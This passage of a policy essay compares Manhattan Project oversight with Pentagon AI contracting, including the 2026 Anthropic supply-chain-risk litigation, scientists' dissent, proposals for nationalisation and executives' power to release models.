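Defenders of these agreements say the ordinary rules are slow and keep new companies out, and GAO's earlier work supports them. Companies told its auditors that they avoided the Pentagon because contracts took so long, they feared for their intellectual property, and they would have needed a separate accounting system for the government. A Space Force team told GAO that a prototype agreement had cut two or three months from a selection process that would normally take five. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, said the agreements had attracted companies that otherwise wouldn't have worked with it.

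Lauren Dailey, who worked out how the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office could use the agreements, said the Pentagon isn't "even an important minority buyer" in the Valley, so it has to change its ways if it wants companies to sell to it. Hegseth accepts that this is a gamble, and says he wants to take more risk in buying to reduce the risk in war.

Four established contractors, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, also received $8.2 billion directly through the agreements between 2021 and 2024, about 13 per cent of the total. Pentagon officials often go back to the ordinary rules when they move from a prototype to a large order. Of 18 weapons projects that GAO examined, ten had switched to standard contracts or planned to, partly because officials wanted to see the companies' costs. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got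 a better deal under a standard contract.

Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's buying under President Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases, but he told the Bulletin that they are the perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. He sees a risk of corruption, and of badly written agreements that make it hard to hold a company to its promises. His support and his concern are both reasonable, because a flexible agreement works about as well as the officials who write it. One part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down requests for production agreements because it didn't have enough experienced people.

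The arguments for speed don't justify keeping the resulting agreement secret. A start-up that can't afford a special accounting system could still let the Pentagon publish the agreement's price and main terms, with the sensitive parts removed. An official would need a few days to do this after the signing, and it wouldn't delay the work.

### Checks then and now

The government owned what it paid for in the Manhattan Project, a check that the Pentagon's AI contracts mostly lack. Groves was responsible for the whole effort, and his officers could enter any building at Hanford and question DuPont's engineers about anything. The scientists who advised him had no financial stake in the bomb. The Pentagon doesn't own the AI models it uses and has to negotiate for information about them. Some of the people who warn it about the models' dangers work for the companies that sell them.

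Groves and his superiors also knew that Congress would find out eventually. This was a real check, but it may have done harm, because officials who expect legislators to see the bills only at the end will want something impressive to show them. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, arguing for using the bomb on the grounds that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and it is hard to disagree.

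In other ways, outsiders have far more power now. No newspaper could have sued for the Oak Ridge contracts in 1944, because the Freedom of Information Act was more than twenty years away. Today auditors can publish embarrassing reports about the Pentagon's records, and a senator can complain in public without endangering a war effort. Engineers at Google and OpenAI have signed open letters about military work, which Groves's scientists could have gone to prison for doing.

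But these checks are slow, and some depend on the Pentagon's cooperation. Hegseth can ignore a senator's letter, and a lawsuit may produce only heavily redacted documents. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, even Groves, who did not favour open government, had told the public roughly how his factories worked.

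## Who decides how the technology is used

In 1945 the American government owned the atomic bomb and the president had final authority over its use, though Harry Truman decided less than people often suppose. On 25 July the air force received orders to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman let the orders stand. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he stopped the atomic bombing and said that nobody could use another bomb without his express authority, a power presidents have kept ever since.

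Nobody holds an equivalent position with AI. Companies own the models, choose when to release them and set the terms of sale. The government decides what the armed forces do, and it can punish a supplier or try to take it over. Engineers can protest or resign, as the bomb's scientists could, though doing so achieved very little then.

### The scientists' dissent

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He resigned in late 1944, after a British colleague told him that Germany wasn't building one. According to Daniel Ellsberg, the authorities used the threat of deportation to stop Rotblat from telling other scientists why he was leaving. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that the reason his colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right.

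The Franck Report, written by Chicago scientists in June 1945, proposed exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of delegates from other countries, instead of using it in a surprise attack. The government asked four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a demonstration could end the war. The four replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in such questions.

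In a petition dated 17 July, Leo Szilard asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. He warned that a country that used it first might be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Seventy scientists signed the petition, but Truman never saw it.

None of this changed the decision, partly because compartmentalisation kept most of the workforce from knowing there was anything to object to. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, and officials who wanted to use the bomb could cite the four physicists.

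In his Common Dreams essay, Eric Ross thinks AI researchers have less excuse than the wartime scientists did. They can't plead a world war, and they can't claim ignorance, because people such as Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers publicly. He wants a worldwide effort to "democratize and demilitarize" technology. His point about excuses is fair, but it complicates his account of the Manhattan Project. If Szilard failed because of secrecy, public warnings should have worked much better, yet Ross complains that the AI race has continued despite them.

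Alex Karp takes nearly the opposite lesson from Oppenheimer, and quotes with some approval his remark about building first and arguing later. In 1945 that sequence left three weeks for argument between the New Mexico test and the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard dated his petition the day after the test, and it was still too late. Oppenheimer wasn't eager for the argument himself. By Edward Teller's account, he talked Teller out of circulating an early version of the petition at Los Alamos.

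Karp could coherently argue that this is how it should work, because elected leaders rather than engineers make such decisions. But that requires the leaders to hear the objections in time, which Truman did not.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have proprietary rights, which one company tried to use in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts, which are undisputed.

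American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI would find and kill people without human control. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon evidently didn't see the limits as a danger, because while they were in force it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, after 18 months of vetting, and gave it a $200 million agreement.

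In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions in emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

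Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

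Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth used two laws. Congress wrote the earlier one with sabotage in mind, and the Pentagon's own instructions had described the danger as foreign spies, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Two days later, with the designation already signed, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

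Anthropic sued on 9 March. The two laws sent the dispute to two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
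| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November | Not in force | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. Officials had first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

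That left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin thought Michael's email and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

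The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on an AI news blog, quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can create a risk without intending harm, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely for ever on old versions "trapped in amber".

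Katsas also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. His finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's account of the same events, although the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive, subversive acts, and that Anthropic had openly enforced a restriction the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

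On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and in September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the move as nearly complete.

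### Whether a supplier may set terms

The government has a strong democratic argument, because voters elected the president and not Amodei. If every supplier could forbid certain uses, the armed forces would fight under rules written by half a dozen companies, and officers might have to check which rules applied to which software. Joel Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

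Two episodes made the worry more concrete. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander would probably not want to call a software company for permission during a battle. Then, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor, identified in news reports as Palantir, about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

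The government also feared that Anthropic might forbid more uses. A government lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). DuPont could not have put new limits on plutonium it had already delivered, but the Pentagon will keep needing new versions of its AI models, so a supplier's opinions continue to matter after the sale.

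Anthropic defends each limit with a different argument. On autonomous weapons, it mostly argued that its models weren't reliable enough. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer who says a product isn't fit for a purpose is usually helping the customer. This objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

The objection to surveillance would not. An agency can already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. It could never employ enough analysts to read everything, but AI could combine the records into a file on almost every American. Much of this might count as a "lawful use". Congress could change the law, but Anthropic thinks a supplier should be able to refuse until it does.

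The Pentagon and Anthropic said they wanted much the same thing, and were mainly fighting over who would have the power to say no. In February a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he was right, accepting Anthropic's two clauses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, but it would have conceded that a supplier could write such clauses. Anthropic could have taken Parnell's word, but a spokesman's statement doesn't bind the next secretary.

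The argument that an elected government should decide how the technology is used is less decisive than it looks, because Congress is elected too and hasn't required AI companies to sell without conditions. The Pentagon made that demand, and Hegseth extended it to all the department's AI contracts in a January memo. A statute on military AI would have far more democratic authority than either his memo or Anthropic's terms of service.

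The dispute is also narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Lin and Thayer disagree about the designation, but both accept that Anthropic may decline the government's business, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. If it had, the government would have kept full control of its operations and Anthropic would have kept its limits, but Hegseth went further and imposed the designation. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and argues in its request for a rehearing that other companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Government supporters can rightly reply that the 2018 law only keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much milder than Hegseth's original order to contractors, but a company with large defence customers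 would still think hard before refusing such demands.

Many people with no stake in Anthropic's business evidently shared this concern and saw a danger in the precedent. In April, fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic and one person, Thayer, filed a brief supporting the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The number of briefs on each side is little evidence of who is right in law.

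### The engineers' letter

Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI also backed its position, publishing an open letter in late February that urged their own companies to hold to the limits Anthropic was defending. In March, employees of both companies filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

Their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway, OpenAI on the day of Hegseth's deadline and Google in April. OpenAI said it had negotiated safeguards. In a memo that soon leaked, Amodei told his staff that these were "safety theater", but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

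In 2018 the Maven protest persuaded Google to give up a contract. The engineers of 2026 were in a weaker position, partly because Hegseth had several suppliers to choose from and had told Amodei so. A company that refused would lose the work to another, and might also be punished as Anthropic was. Engineers at a single company can make trouble for their employer, but they could deny the Pentagon a technology only by acting together with engineers at every other company that makes it. The letter was an attempt at this, whereas Rotblat couldn't even tell the people in the next office why he was leaving the Manhattan Project.

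The engineers still have some power that such a letter doesn't measure. A company can't easily replace its best researchers, and it may avoid some contracts because it expects those researchers to object. Nobody outside the company would see those decisions. As companies use AI for more of their research, though, they will depend less on any one engineer's willingness to do the work.

### Nationalisation

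Karp thinks companies that refuse to work with the military are inviting the government to take them over. At a conference held by the venture firm a16z in March 2026, he said that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also "screw[ed] the military", the result would be "nationalization of our technology". He predicted that the left and right would come to agree on this even if they agreed on nothing else. Gioino (2026) points out in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* that Palantir had a lot to lose from the dispute. It plugs outside models, including Claude, into the software it sells to the military, so blacklisting Anthropic could force Palantir to rebuild products mid-contract.

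This is plausible as a political forecast, and Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a takeover for other reasons, but it is less persuasive as a reason to comply. A company that gives the government whatever it asks for in order to stay private keeps its profits but gives up control over how its technology is used, which is much of what it would lose through nationalisation.

Karp was right that the left would take up the idea. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, or "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the companies without paying their owners, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to do it. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or a few rich men will rule.

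Ackerman's evidence includes a bill that Anthropic has drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model's release only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. He has a better point about who wrote the bill, because a state that takes its rules from the companies isn't fully in charge of them, whatever the law says about who commands the army. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, similarly told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI companies have gained influence over security policy by presenting too much regulation as a threat to national security.

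Ackerman's plan faces serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Defense Production Act lets it direct a company's production but not take ownership of the company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Lin cited that case in her ruling, though she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's ban had broken the same rule. A lawful takeover of the AI companies would almost certainly need an act of Congress and an enormous amount of money.

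Ackerman wants the public to control AI, but if the government owned it, officials appointed by the president would run it day to day. If the government had owned Claude in February 2026, there would have been no supplier to refuse Hegseth. State ownership of the bomb worked this way in 1945, when the people who understood it best could only petition the government.

Congress could prevent this by law. In 1946 it transferred the bomb project from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so nationalised AI companies wouldn't have to belong to the Pentagon. A new commission could adopt Anthropic's two limits as its own rules, with far more legitimacy than a company has. But the president kept the power to decide whether to use the bomb, and an AI commission might not restrain a president either.

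### Releasing a model

A military contract governs only the military's use of a model. The heads of AI companies also decide when to release models to everyone else, and Gibbons compares this power to the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which he can use from anywhere on Earth. Either Altman or Amodei could release a model that later helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, although neither has the president's power to kill millions of people in half an hour.

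Gibbons finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. Some members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to launch a nuclear first strike, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to take part in the decision.

The comparison exaggerates the power of chief executives in one respect. They have to obey the law, and their boards can dismiss them. Altman's quick return to OpenAI after his dismissal suggests that a board isn't a very strong check, but a president who orders a launch faces no comparable check before the missiles leave.

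In another respect, the comparison supports reform more strongly than Gibbons does. The main argument for letting a president decide alone is that enemy missiles could arrive within about half an hour, before he had time to consult. Releasing an AI model has no such deadline. A company tests a model for weeks before selling it, which is enough time for someone outside the company to agree or object. Making the White House's voluntary 30-day review compulsory would delay some products, but for models whose weights anyone can download, the review would be the last chance to stop a mistake, because nobody can recall the copies.
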